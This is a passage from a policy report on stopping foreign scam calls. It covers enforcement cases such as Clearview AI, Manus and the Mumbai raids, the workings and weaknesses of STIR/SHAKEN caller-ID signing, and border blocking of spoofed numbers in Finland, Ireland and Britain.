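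These rules should work reasonably well for large companies that want to sell openly in Europe or Korea, but they do little about operators that don't. A fraudster will not appoint a representative, and the Korean thresholds exempt small operators anyway.

### Clearview AI and the unpaid European fines

The case of Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, shows what can happen when a foreign company ignores European regulators. Clearview collected billions of photos from the internet without asking the people in them, and sold police forces a tool for searching them by face. The EU's data protection law applies to foreign companies that monitor people in the Union, and already required many of them to appoint a representative there.

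Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total about €96 million. Italy also ordered Clearview to appoint a representative in the European Union.

Clearview called the Dutch fine unenforceable and said it had no place of business or customers in the EU. It did not file a formal objection. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that Clearview was ignoring the EU's fines and bans and that regulators had found no way to enforce them.

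Britain's case against Clearview shows that winning on the other two kinds of jurisdiction may do little to help a regulator. The British regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that British data protection law did not cover Clearview's work for foreign police forces. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back. Three years after the fine, the two sides were still arguing about whether the regulator could impose it, and had not yet addressed how to collect it.

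The fines may still have helped to keep Clearview out of the European market. Regulators could also act against its European users, as Sweden did in 2021 when it fined its own police 2.5 million kronor for using the tool. But the company kept its database, even though it is based in a friendly country with reliable courts. An operator hiding in a less cooperative country would be even harder to reach.

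The Dutch regulator has since said it was investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable, and noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its executives. Personal liability could put pressure on directors who want to travel to Europe, even if the company stays out.

### How China kept its hold on Manus

China had much more success with Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose AI agent. Manus was founded in Beijing and announced in July 2025 that it had moved to Singapore, which Fortune (2026) describes as a popular destination for Chinese companies that want to distance themselves from China. In December Meta announced that it was buying Manus and that Manus would close its Chinese operations. The deal was worth around $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

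The Chinese government objected, although the buyer was American and the company was by then based in Singapore. China's commerce ministry announced a review on 8 January 2026. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both travelled there from Singapore, where they lived. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), citing the Financial Times.

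On 27 April the commission's office for reviewing foreign investments ordered the two companies to undo the deal, as The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reported. Meta had completed the purchase four months earlier, but it complied. By mid-2026 Meta had begun to cut Manus off from its internal systems, and Manus's founders were trying to raise about $1 billion to buy the company back. According to Tom's Hardware, this was the first time Beijing had forcibly reversed a completed cross-border AI acquisition.

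Manus had moved its headquarters and core team, but it still had assets in China, and the government argued that it relied on Chinese talent and technology. Most importantly, the founders were willing to return when officials called them. China could therefore act against people and property on its own territory without Singapore's help.

Other governments could not easily copy this. Beijing routinely stops people from leaving while it investigates them, whereas most democracies need a court's approval or a criminal charge. The case was also about who could own the company, and nobody accused Manus's agent of harming anyone. The founders were well-known businesspeople with a $2 billion deal to save, while someone who runs a fraud through AI agents would be very unlikely to accept an invitation to discuss it. But the case suggests that a regulator should check whether an operator still has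 staff, property or family at home before concluding that the operator is out of reach.

### The 2016 raids in India

A regulator needs no power abroad if the host country's police are willing to act. On the night of 4 October 2016, police raided call centres in Mira Road, a suburb of Mumbai, and detained more than 700 people. The callers had posed as officials of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, and threatened Americans with arrest over unpaid taxes.

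Reports of tax impersonators to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organization, fell by more than 90% in the weeks after the raid. News of a scam tends to increase complaints, so publicity about the raid is unlikely to explain the drop.

It is harder to tell how much of the drop the Indian police caused. On 27 October the US Justice Department announced charges against 56 people and five Indian call centres, and arrested 20 people in the United States. Many of them were "runners", who collected the victims' money and passed it on. The callers lost many workers and part of their payment system in the same month.

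By July 2018 American courts had sentenced more than 20 members of the network who worked in the United States, some to as long as 20 years, but the 32 defendants in India had not yet appeared in an American court. One of them, Hitesh Patel, flew to Singapore that September, where the authorities arrested him at America's request. Singapore extradited him in 2019, and he received a 20-year sentence in 2020.

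Other callers soon began posing as Social Security officials. The FTC received about 3,200 reports of such calls in 2017 and more than 35,000 in 2018. The Social Security recording of early 2019 was an example of this newer scam. The raids clearly reduced tax scams, but tax complaints alone would overstate the effect on fraudulent calls as a whole.

### Later joint operations

Cooperation between the two countries has since become more regular. Since 2022, India's Central Bureau of Investigation has run a series of operations against cybercrime, called Chakra, with the FBI and other foreign police forces. The FBI reported more than 200 arrests in India from joint operations in 2024, several times as many as in 2023.

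However, Americans reported losing almost $1.9 billion to tech support and government impersonation scams in 2024, up from about $1.3 billion in 2023. The FBI associates both kinds of scam mainly with call centres in South Asia. Losses might have risen more without the arrests, and some of the effect may have come later. But 200 arrests are few for an industry in which a single group of call centres can employ several hundred people.

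The 2016 raids had an advantage over most later ones because they hit a group that made a large share of one type of call and the American arrests followed almost immediately. When many separate call centres use the same script, closing a few leaves the others free to call the same people and hire the staff who lost their jobs.

### Scam compounds that moved

The scam compounds of Southeast Asia are an even harder target. In these guarded complexes, mostly in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, workers, many held against their will, defraud people around the world. The compounds mainly use messages and fake investments instead of robocalls, but police face the same problem that the operators can leave.

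In 2023 China pressured the authorities and armed groups in northern Myanmar, which handed over more than 40,000 suspects by the end of the year. Many scam bosses moved to Cambodia or to Myawaddy, a town on Myanmar's border with Thailand. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet connections to several border areas, including Myawaddy, and local militias released about 7,000 people from scam compounds. The compounds switched to generators and satellite internet, and by autumn satellite images showed new buildings going up.

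Myanmar's army then raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, in October 2025. More than 1,500 people fled across the river to Thailand within days. In April 2025, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime had warned that scam operations were spreading to more remote parts of the region, and to Africa, the Pacific and Latin America.

The US Treasury estimates that Americans lost at least $10 billion to scams based in Southeast Asia in 2024, 66% more than the year before. These losses came after the mass arrests in northern Myanmar but before the raids of 2025. China had prioritized its own citizens, and some of the gangs may have responded by choosing more victims elsewhere.

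Arrests seem to reduce fraud when police catch the organizers, when few other groups can take over the work, and when the next safe location is hard to reach. The Mumbai raids met at least the second condition for a while. In Myanmar, the police or army mostly caught workers, while the organizers had money, armed protectors and a border nearby.

An operator who uses AI agents would find it even easier to move. The call centres in Mira Road needed hundreds of employees, any of whom could talk to the police, and the compounds need land, guards and a steady supply of workers. An operator with agents might need only a few people and some rented computers, possibly in a third country. Police could still arrest those people, and each arrest would matter more, but they would first have to identify them.

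## Authenticating caller ID

American authorities can seldom arrest or fine a caller abroad, so they have also tried to make the calls less convincing, starting with the false number on the victim's screen. The TRACED Act of 2019 required the FCC to make phone companies adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a system for digitally signing caller ID. STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) is the group of internet engineers that designed the protocols. SHAKEN (Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs) is the American phone industry's specification for using them.

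### How a phone company signs a call

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The phone company keeps one key private and signs with it. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature came from that company and that nobody has altered the signed information since. The process works roughly as follows, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a set of proposed rules with a long account of how the present system works:

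1. The phone company obtains a token, which shows that it may take part. To qualify, it needs an industry company code and must file a revenue form with the FCC.
2. It presents the token to one of 11 approved certification authorities, which issues a certificate for its key. Certificates expire, so the company has to return with its token for new ones.
3. When a customer makes a call, the originating provider creates a small data file called a PASSporT. The file contains the calling number, the provider's identity and an attestation, a letter that states how much the provider knows about the caller and the number.
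4. The provider signs the file and adds it to the SIP message that sets up the call, along with the location of its public key. Intermediate providers pass this information along.
5. The terminating provider uses the public key to check the signature, and can then decide how to treat the call.

The attestation has three levels:

| Level | What the signing company claims |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the internet-based network, it can identify its customer, and it has verified that the customer may use the number |
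| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the customer's right to the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B |

Only an A means that the signing company claims the number is genuine. Calls with a B or C may be legitimate, but the company doesn't know enough to rule out spoofing.

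The terminating provider usually feeds the attestation and other evidence, such as calling patterns, into software that can block a call or label it "Scam Likely". A wrong attestation can lead the software to let a fraudster's call through or block a hospital's. The system doesn't cover text messages. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FCC declined to require authentication for them because the available methods needed more study.

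A valid signature also doesn't show that the caller is honest. Prasad and colleagues compare a signature to a postmark, which shows where a letter entered the mail. A fraudster who rents a real number and gives the phone company a real name can properly receive an A. Signatures for AI agents, which a later section discusses, have the same limitation.

### What happens to a call from abroad

A foreign call has often passed through several companies before it reaches a gateway provider, and it usually has no American signature. The gateway provider has no relationship with the caller. If the call displays an American number and will continue over an internet-based network, the provider must sign it, normally at level C.

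That signature shows where the call entered the country, but not who made it or whether the number is real. If the rule had existed in 2019, TollFreeDeals would have had to sign the calls it received from India, and AT&T or Verizon could have seen at once which company had let them in. Investigators would still have had to trace the calls abroad from there.

A terminating provider can't simply block every call with a C attestation either, because calls from an American bank's overseas call centre may also get one. The FCC has defended the requirement by saying that a C "is better than no attestation and has value". A blunter alternative, covered in the next section, is to block foreign calls that show a domestic number.

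The phone industry is also working on cross-border authentication, which would let the receiving company verify a call from end to end even if it came from a country that has not adopted STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC has asked whether American authorities would have jurisdiction to act if someone misused it. The FCC already has this problem with fines. If nobody can punish a foreign company for signing calls falsely, the receiving company has little reason to trust its signature.

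Foreign callers can also avoid a C by making their calls look domestic. The American Bankers Association and other business groups told the FCC that most illegal calls start inside the United States, because the callers set up American phone companies to place them. The first call can carry an A, and once the victim answers, a second call over the internet connects the victim to a scammer overseas. This arrangement may help reconcile the bankers' data with the view that most illegal robocalls come from abroad, since the people behind a call and the company that places it can be in different countries.

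The FCC has proposed defining a foreign phone company as one created or incorporated outside the United States. A company that an Indian call centre owner incorporates in Delaware would therefore be domestic. The FCC hopes other phone companies will recognise such fronts when they check whom they do business with.

### Signatures lost on older networks

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use SIP, the internet-based protocol. Many American phone companies still connect some calls through older equipment, usually called TDM (time-division multiplexing), which can't carry the signature. A signed call that crosses even one such link loses its signature, even if it later returns to an internet-based network. A later company can sign the call again, but only with a C, because it did not originate the call. Congress exempted the older parts of networks from the signing requirement for as long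 as they can't handle SIP.

TransNexus, a company that sells call-signing software, publishes monthly figures on how many calls arrive signed. According to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, the data come from well over a hundred phone companies, which received signed calls from 1,494 others. TransNexus told the FCC that the share of calls in its sample that arrived signed had fallen from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, more than four years after the main deadline.

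TransNexus blames the fall at least partly on calls that cross older networks. Some calls do so because phone companies automatically choose the cheapest route. But a group of trade associations led by ACA International, which represents debt collectors, told the FCC that scammers deliberately send calls over older links to remove the signatures. This is plausible, because a missing signature hides which company vouched for the call. The FCC is still asking how often it happens. TransNexus's customers also may not be typical of all phone companies.

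Calls also go unsigned for reasons other than older networks. ZipDX, a conference-calling company whose chief executive campaigns against robocalls, reported that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks. The FCC suspects that some providers in the other 35% could have signed but chose not to, possibly to hide who they or their customers were.

### Staggered deadlines

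The signing requirement came into force in stages, from June 2021 for large phone companies to June 2023 for gateway providers. Companies with 100,000 or fewer lines also had until June 2023, but the FCC brought the date forward by a year for small companies without their own network equipment because it considered them a likely source of illegal robocalls. In 2023 the FCC decided that the first American intermediate provider on a call's path must sign the call if the originating provider has not.

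For two years after the main deadline, a foreign call could enter the country without anyone having to sign it. A study of STIR/SHAKEN's effect on foreign calls should therefore use June 2023 as the starting date.

### How robocallers adapted

The best public evidence on signed robocalls comes from the Robocall Observatory, the university honeypot described earlier, which began recording signatures in November 2021. About 60% of the unsolicited calls it received that month were signed, and by May 2024 the share was about 80%. Prasad and colleagues conclude that robocallers have adapted to the system.

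Their paper gives totals for the whole period and percentages for 2024. Subtracting one from the other gives the approximate mix of calls before 2024:

| Attestation | Observatory, Nov 2021 to Dec 2023 | Observatory, Jan to May 2024 | RRAPTOR, Jan to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 51% | 44% |
| B | 22% | 14% | 13% |
| C | 9% | 14% | 24% |
| Unsigned | 41% | 21% | 18% |

On average, about 59% of the Observatory's calls before 2024 had a signature, no higher than in the first month, so most of the lasting increase must have come late. That timing fits the June 2023 deadlines. The share of calls with a C grew, as one would expect once gateway providers had to sign, but the share with an A grew much more.

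The totals also imply that the Observatory received about a third fewer calls per day in 2024 than in the earlier period, while the number with an A rose by about a fifth. Unsigned calls fell by about two-thirds. The callers who used to send them may have given up or found a phone company that would sign for them, but the honeypot data don't show which.

Unwanted calls to the honeypots were more likely to have a signature than the calls in TransNexus's sample, which include ordinary calls. The Observatory's numbers are internet lines, so calls to them may cross fewer old links than calls to the average phone. The difference therefore doesn't show that a signature is a sign of a robocall.

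### Whether signing reduced spoofing

Complaints to the FCC are a rough measure of whether signing reduced spoofing. Complaints about misleading caller ID fell by 30% from 2021 to 2022, just after large phone companies had to start signing calls, but this looks like part of a general decline. Complaints about sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry fell by 28% over the same period, and signing has no direct effect on whether a telemarketer respects the registry.

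Gateway signing can't explain any decrease in complaints or calls between 2021 and 2022, because the gateway deadline came a year later. A count of all robocalls is a poor measure of spoofing, since some robocalls show the caller's real number.

The figures look more promising for the system from 2022 to 2024, when complaints about misleading caller ID fell by another 27% while complaints about sales calls to registered numbers rose by 3%. This is what one would expect if signing had made spoofing less attractive, but it is weak evidence because people often can't tell whether a number is false, and other measures against robocalls took effect in the same years.

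Even if spoofing did decline, some callers may have switched to real numbers. Prasad and colleagues cite robocallers' growing use of legitimate numbers for bulk calls, which phone companies then sign. They recommend that phone companies limit robocallers' access to such numbers. Calls to their honeypot declined, but they could not attribute the decline to any single cause.

### Wrong attestations and the Lingo Telecom case

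Many phone companies also give an A to calls that don't deserve one. The clearest evidence comes from calls that display an invalid number. Nobody can have the right to use such a number, so an A is always wrong. TNS, the analytics company, reported that in the first half of 2025 certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls with invalid numbers, compared with 57% for other carriers.

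The TNS figures don't show how common invalid numbers are, and a fraudster who wants people to answer is more likely to spoof a real number. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half were signed with an A or B attestation. But a provider can give a B without confirming that the caller has the right to use the number, so some of those signatures may have been correct.

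Lingo Telecom made this kind of mistake in January 2024, when it gave an A to 3,978 calls that spoofed a number and played an AI-generated imitation of Biden's voice. According to the FCC, Lingo relied on its customer's general certification that the customer had a verified association with the numbers it used. Lingo did not establish that this was true of the number on these calls.

The industry's technical standard gave phone companies a lot of room to do this. It leaves each provider to decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number, and warns only that its reputation may depend on how strict it is. There are also two common situations in which an honest provider lacks the necessary information:

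- A business gets its number from one phone company and places its calls through another. The second company can identify the business but doesn't know whether the number belongs to it.
- A business buys its service from a reseller. The company that signs the call knows the reseller, but may know nothing about the business.

Some providers have self-interested reasons for assigning the wrong level. An A-level attestation makes a call look more trustworthy, which helps a provider that earns money from robocallers. ZipDX has also given the FCC evidence that providers may assign too low a level when they want a call to attract less scrutiny.

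### Little risk of losing the right to sign

The system was supposed to include its own way to discipline such companies. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), which the phone industry organised in 2018, sets the system's rules and can revoke the token that a company needs to obtain certificates, without which it can't sign calls.

The STI-GA told FCC staff that it had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative, except when a company failed to pay its fees or supply revenue data. It did revoke some tokens after the FCC took enforcement action. In other cases it contacted companies about improper attestations, and they fixed the problem and kept or regained their tokens. As far as the FCC knows, the STI-GA has never suspended or removed a certification authority.

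The FCC thinks the STI-GA may be too forgiving and may rely too heavily on formal complaints, but the STI-GA (2026) writes that it "reacted quickly and appropriately" in 2025. Letting companies correct honest mistakes is reasonable. But a phone company that serves robocallers can send a huge number of calls before anyone complains, and then keep its token by promising to improve.

### Two tests of success

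The TRACED Act requires the FCC to assess STIR/SHAKEN every three years. In its first assessment, in 2022, the FCC found the system effective as designed at authenticating caller ID, but added that the benefits depend on providers applying the standards properly. TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*, which summarises the assessment, notes that some providers may have been applying the standards inconsistently or incorrectly.

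Critics want to judge the system by its effect on illegal calls. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade associations of phone companies, told the FCC that illegal robocalls "remain persistently high" despite widespread signing. They want the FCC to set rules for connecting networks over the internet and to support signatures that include a verified name as well as a number.

In 2025 the FCC moved towards the critics' test when it asked, in *Wireline Competition Bureau Seeks Comment on Two Periodic TRACED Act Obligations*, how effective STIR/SHAKEN was "as a tool to combat illegal robocalls". Most of the recurring complaints in the replies were about how the system operates in practice. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* counted eight replies that mentioned older networks and five that mentioned improper A-level attestations.

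The FCC's original test is fair for judging the technology, since a signature can't stop a caller from lying. But it is a low standard for a system that Congress ordered in a law against robocalls. The critics' test doesn't isolate the effect of signing. Illegal calls could remain common even if signing had prevented many more, and a fall might be due to arrests or better blocking.

It would be more useful to know what share of calls with an A display a number the caller has no right to use. If that share were small, terminating providers could trust an A and concentrate on other calls. TNS's figures don't show this, because they give the share of calls with invalid numbers that have an A.

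### The proposals of May 2026

On 20 May 2026 the FCC voted 3–0 to propose a set of changes (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Commissioner Olivia Trusty said that inconsistent adherence to the system had produced "uneven results that undermine consumer trust in verified calls" (Trusty, 2026). The FCC would have to vote again to make the proposals binding.

The proposals would write the three attestation levels into FCC rules and specify what a provider must do before giving an A. A provider could give an A if it had assigned the number to the customer itself. A reseller could instead present a delegate certificate, a digital document in which the company that issued the number confirms the right to use it. A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers, which Lingo accepted, would not be enough. Resellers that deal directly with callers would have to choose the attestation level, because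 they know the callers best.

A provider that broke these rules would face a base fine of $1,000 per call. For Lingo's 3,978 calls, the total would be almost $4 million, about four times what the company agreed to pay. Like other FCC fines, this one would be binding only if the Justice Department sued and won. The FCC also wants the STI-GA to collect information from traceback investigators and analytics companies, and to remove repeat offenders permanently.

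Other proposals deal with missing signatures. Phone companies could no longer deliberately send a call over an older network if they were able to use one that preserves the signature. They would have to block most unsigned calls that arrive over SIP from other American companies and show a North American number. The FCC recognises that the blocking rule could backfire, because companies that serve robocallers might switch entirely from SIP to older links, where the rule would not apply.

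Stricter attestation could also hurt legitimate callers. Convo, which provides sign-language interpreters for deaf people's phone calls, says its phone company plans to give those calls a C. Convo fears other companies will then block the calls or label them as spam. The FCC has asked whether it should require an A for calls from such services.

Gateway providers would be exempt from having to block unsigned calls, because foreign calls can legitimately reach them without a signature. A gateway provider would still sign the call with a C attestation and pass it on, so the next company would not have to block it. The new attestation rules would therefore constrain American companies that act as fronts for foreign callers more than calls that arrive openly from abroad.

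## Blocking foreign calls that show a domestic number

Several countries have a simpler rule against false numbers on foreign calls. If a call from abroad shows a domestic number, the phone company that brings it into the country must block the call or hide the number, unless the number belongs to a customer who is travelling. The caller's country doesn't have to cooperate, because the rule binds only domestic phone companies. Many of the Social Security calls of 2019 came from India but showed American numbers, so a rule like this would have blocked them or hidden their numbers if TollFreeDeals had obeyed it.

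### Telling a traveller from a spoofer

Landline numbers are the easy case because a landline stays in one place, so a call from abroad that shows a domestic landline number is probably spoofed. The main exception is a business that uses an overseas call centre but shows its domestic number. According to the FCC's summary in the Federal Register (2025), Britain lets such calls through if the foreign phone company's customer has the right to use the number, which the company can show with evidence of who assigned it.

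Mobile numbers are harder, because a Finn on holiday in Spain who phones home makes a foreign call with a genuine Finnish number. Finnish operators therefore tell each other whether a given phone is currently abroad, using a verification service run by a company called Numpac, as Traficom, Finland's communications regulator, explains. In outline, a check of this kind works as follows:

1. A call arrives from a foreign phone company and shows a domestic mobile number.
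2. The company that receives it asks the operator that serves the number whether the phone is abroad. The operator knows, because a foreign network has to get the customer's details from it before the phone can roam there.
3. If the phone is abroad, the call goes through. If the phone is at home, the call can't have come from it, and the company blocks the call.

The answer shows only where the phone is. A fraudster's call would get through if it happened to show the number of someone on holiday abroad, but most people are in their home country on any given day.

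Newer networks make the separate check unnecessary for some calls. *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), a policy statement from the British regulator Ofcom, explains that when a British customer calls home over a foreign 4G or 5G network, the call travels through the customer's own operator, which checks the number. A call over an older 2G or 3G network may instead pass through a series of other companies and enter Britain through one that has no link to the customer's operator, a route that spoofed calls can also use.

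### Finland, Ireland and the United Kingdom

| Country | Landline numbers | Mobile numbers | Official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Blocked from July 2022 | Blocked after a roaming check from October 2023 | Over 200,000 calls blocked on the busiest days of the first two weeks; later about 500,000 a month |
| Ireland | Blocked from October 2024 | Blocked after a roaming check from October 2024 | About 125 million calls blocked from October 2024 to March 2026 |
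| United Kingdom | Blocked under guidance fully in effect since January 2025 | Hidden from July 2027 unless verified | About 1% of all calls entering the major networks blocked, as of 2026 |

Finland has the strongest results. In the first two weeks of mobile blocking, about 60% of the calls from abroad that showed a Finnish mobile number were fake, according to Traficom's *Obligations of the Regulation come into effect* (2023). Finns lost €7.1 million to fake technical support calls in 2020 and 2021. After landline blocking began in July 2022, they lost €600 to such calls in the rest of that year.

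The regulation is probably not the only cause of this. Elisa and Traficom's *Scam call and payment fraud prevention*, an application for a European crime prevention award, reports that criminals took less than €3,000 in 2022. If that covers the whole year, losses had already collapsed before July. Elisa, Finland's largest operator, had started blocking spoofed calls in 2021, but it has only about 40% of the market. So other operators may have started early too, or callers may have lost interest in Finland once so many of their calls failed. Elisa's press release *Finnish call blocking solution reveals phone scammers' playbook* reports that scammers kept trying for only a couple of weeks in 2021.

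The award application is also not an independent evaluation, because Elisa sells the blocking system to other countries and Traficom wrote the rules. They estimate that the system pays for itself in three to five weeks but keep the costs confidential.

NCSC-FI (2025), the national cyber security centre, reports that "as many as 90%" of calls from abroad to Finnish numbers once had a false caller ID, and that scam calls then fell to about 10% and later to 3%. The 90% figure seems to apply to the worst days. Elisa's figure for July 2021, before it began blocking, was about 75%, and a drop from that level to 3% would still be very large.

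Ireland has published the most useful breakdown of blocked calls. In the presentation *Nuisance Communications Interventions in Ireland*, McBride (2026), an official at the regulator ComReg, counts 91.2 million blocked calls that spoofed Irish mobile numbers and 26.7 million that spoofed landlines. Most of the remaining 6 million or so showed numbers that had not been allocated to any phone company. Phone companies blocked about 7 million calls a month on average, but the monthly totals vary a lot. They blocked over 18 million in September 2025 alone, according to The Irish Times' *Scam calls from UK +44 numbers in Ireland* (2025).

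Irish companies had already blocked some calls voluntarily. By Commsrisk's account, the monthly number of blocked calls rose to between three and six times its earlier level after the rules became compulsory. ComReg's *Nuisance Communications Scam Call Interventions Update December 2025* (2025) has a higher total, 131 million, even though its period ended five months earlier, because that period began in February 2023 and the total includes voluntary blocks.

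### Britain's loopholes

The British rules at first covered only one of the two numbers that every call carries. Phone companies use the network number to identify where a call came from, while the presentation number appears on the recipient's screen. In November 2022, according to Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls*, the regulator told companies to block foreign calls with a spoofed British network number. The companies then reported that foreign calls with British numbers were still a problem, since a caller could put in a false presentation number. Ofcom extended the guidance to presentation numbers in 2024.

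When BT, the largest landline company, began blocking foreign calls that showed spoofed British landline numbers, it stopped up to a million a day in the first month. But the guidance exempted mobile numbers to avoid blocking travellers' calls, and some phone companies told Ofcom that scammers seemed to be switching to mobile numbers. In early 2026 Ofcom asked the mobile operators for data. They were receiving about six times as many foreign calls with British mobile numbers as they knew to be genuine. Individual operators' estimates ranged from four to thirteen times.

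Not all the other calls are fraudulent, because some people rent "virtual" mobile numbers from internet phone services, which may place their calls from a data centre abroad. Still, Ofcom thinks criminals probably make tens or even hundreds of millions of calls a year with spoofed British mobile numbers. A rule for landlines alone seems to miss most of the problem, since phone companies in Ireland blocked more than three spoofed mobile numbers for every spoofed landline number.

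Ofcom decided in July 2026 to have phone companies hide unverified mobile numbers instead of blocking the calls. It worried that blocking would cut off genuine travellers on 2G and 3G networks. British customers can also keep their number when they change operator, so a roaming query might have to pass through several companies while the caller waits. Checking a shared database could be faster, but someone would have to pay for it and protect what would amount to a list of customers who are abroad.

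The consumer group Which? disagreed that blocking would be too onerous and pointed out that Ofcom hadn't estimated the cost. The complaint is reasonable, because Finland and Ireland already run such checks. Ofcom replied that some countries have fewer operators or license their gateway companies, which makes checks easier to organise. Ofcom may reconsider blocking as older networks disappear.

Hiding the number is also a weaker remedy. In an Ofcom survey from February 2026, 24% of phone users said they were likely to answer a call from an unfamiliar British mobile number, compared with 17% for a withheld number and 8% for an international number with an unfamiliar country code. If people behave as they say, a fraudster whose spoofed number is hidden will get an answer from about twice as many people as one who shows a real foreign number.

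Germany has hidden domestic numbers on calls from abroad since December 2021, also with an exception for mobiles, according to *Adoption of Caller ID Authentication Technology and Other Techniques to Combat Robocalls*, a 2022 report by the North American Numbering Council (NANC), which advises the FCC.

### Singapore and Australia

Singapore helped Finland pioneer the roaming check, and ComReg's *Nuisance Communication Update* (2025) acknowledges that talks with both countries' regulators greatly helped Ireland.

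Australia's rules are broader and require phone companies to identify, trace and block scam calls. Telstra, the market leader, has reported blocking around 18 million calls a month, according to Commsrisk. Telstra's own figure covers all scam calls, so it doesn't show how many came from abroad with an Australian number. According to SBS's *'New weapon of choice'* (2025), reports to the government's Scamwatch service fell by 24% in the first half of 2025, but Australians lost more money to scams. Those figures cover all scams, including ones that don't involve a phone call.

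### What a count of blocked calls can show

Each blocked call is a failed attempt, so these counts are good evidence that the filters work, but they are much weaker evidence about harm. An unanswered call costs the caller nothing, and software can try again at once with another number. Ten blocked calls may therefore be ten failed attempts to reach the same person.

It is also unclear whether a regulator should want a high count of blocked calls. Ireland's 18 million blocked calls in September 2025 could reflect better filters or more scam calls that month. Finland's count fell from more than 200,000 on the worst days to about 16,000 on an average day. Peak days and averages aren't strictly comparable, but the fall suggests that many callers stopped trying, which is better than having to keep blocking them.

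Surveys can show whether people notice a difference. In February 2025, 42% of British phone users said they had received a suspicious call in the previous three months, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom UK to Restrict Number Spoofing to Tackle Scam Calls from Abroad* (2025). A year later, Ofcom put the figure at 37%. This modest fall doesn't reflect changes in how many suspicious calls each person gets. Someone who used to get ten and now gets one would give the same answer both times.

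Research that ComReg commissioned in 2022 estimated that scam calls and texts caused 365,000 cases of fraud and €309 million of harm in Ireland. Repeating that study would reveal more about the rules' effect than another year of blocked-call counts, because it would measure harm to victims. In Finland, losses from technical support calls almost disappeared, but people still lost €62.9 million to scams of all kinds in 2024, according to Traficom (2025). The value of attempted digital fraud then rose to €148 million in 2025 (Finance Finland, *Total value of attempted digital fraud climbed to €148 million*). The border rule seems to have closed off one method of fraud without reducing fraud overall.

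### How callers responded

Some callers now use foreign numbers. Cork Safety Alerts' *Surge in +44 Scam Calls Targeting Irish Phone Users Ahead of Christmas* (2025) describes a wave of calls with British numbers just before Christmas 2025, many of them offering a job and asking the listener to "add me on WhatsApp". Irish companies couldn't use the roaming check on these calls because the numbers belonged to another country. ComReg responded with a "voice firewall" that looks for unusual patterns in call traffic, which RTÉ reported was due in the first half of 2026. By March it had blocked about 119,000 calls, a tiny share of the total, but it had only just started.

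In Finland, Traficom warned in 2023 that callers could hide their number or use foreign numbers beginning with +29, which look like the 0295 numbers of Finnish authorities. Elisa has since seen callers try the same person from several countries' numbers in quick succession. Its newer service for blocking unwanted foreign calls stopped about 800 a day at first. That is far fewer than the spoofed calls of earlier years, but only some customers were using the service.

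Other callers obtain real domestic numbers, for example by running many SIM cards at once in a "SIM farm". Traficom points out, however, that operators and police can do much more about a Finnish subscription than about a call from abroad. A domestic operator can cancel the SIM card, and someone inside the country may have to look after the equipment.

Scammers have also moved to other channels. NCSC-FI (2025) describes a growing number of scam attempts on Microsoft Teams and instant messaging services such as WhatsApp. Phone companies can't check these attempts at the border.

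### The honeypot in 65 countries

If blocking at the border works better than signing, countries that block should receive fewer scam calls than the United States. In June 2026 Altwlkany and colleagues published the first honeypot study that seems to cover enough countries for this comparison. They used more than 100,000 phone numbers in 65 countries and logged 8.7 million calls over nine months. From these they collected 677 recordings and 839 transcripts of robocalls in English, Spanish, Chinese and Polish, and sorted the transcripts into 28 campaigns.

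They conclude that robocalls are an international problem but a much more severe one in the United States. This is evidence that Americans don't just complain about them more.

The gap is very weak evidence about which policy works, though. The United States is a large, rich country where one script in English or Spanish can reach most people. It also has an unusually large telemarketing industry, and Commsrisk's *US Scam Robocalls Up 55%; STIR/SHAKEN Down 6.5%* (2025) points out that many calls legal there would be illegal elsewhere. The study counts any unsolicited call with a recorded or artificial voice as a robocall, fraudulent or not, so ordinary telemarketing could widen the gap.

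Altwlkany and colleagues also write that STIR/SHAKEN has "frankly, not been effective", relying on the earlier work by Prasad's group. To test border blocking, researchers would need to keep the same phone numbers in a country before and after it adopted the rule, and compare them with phone numbers in a similar country that did not.

### Why the United States relied on signing

Congress made the basic choice in the TRACED Act. When the FCC extended signing to foreign calls in 2022, it said this might encourage other countries to adopt STIR/SHAKEN.

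Commsrisk's *US Hypocrisy on International Cooperation Shown in FCC Vote* argued at the time that the FCC was protecting a failing policy and ignoring cheaper methods that other countries already used. It quoted Verizon, which had told the FCC that the benefits of requiring companies in the middle of a call's path to sign the call were "illusory" and that other tools would work better. Commsrisk's editor is not neutral, because he promotes a rival to STIR/SHAKEN, but few other countries have followed the US in choosing that system. Canada is the main one, and France has also chosen it.

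Commsrisk blames large American companies, which want to show a corporate number on calls they make from elsewhere. Market size probably matters too. A roaming check requires every mobile operator to answer queries from every company that brings calls into the country, which is far easier to arrange in Finland than in a network of over 1,000 phone companies.

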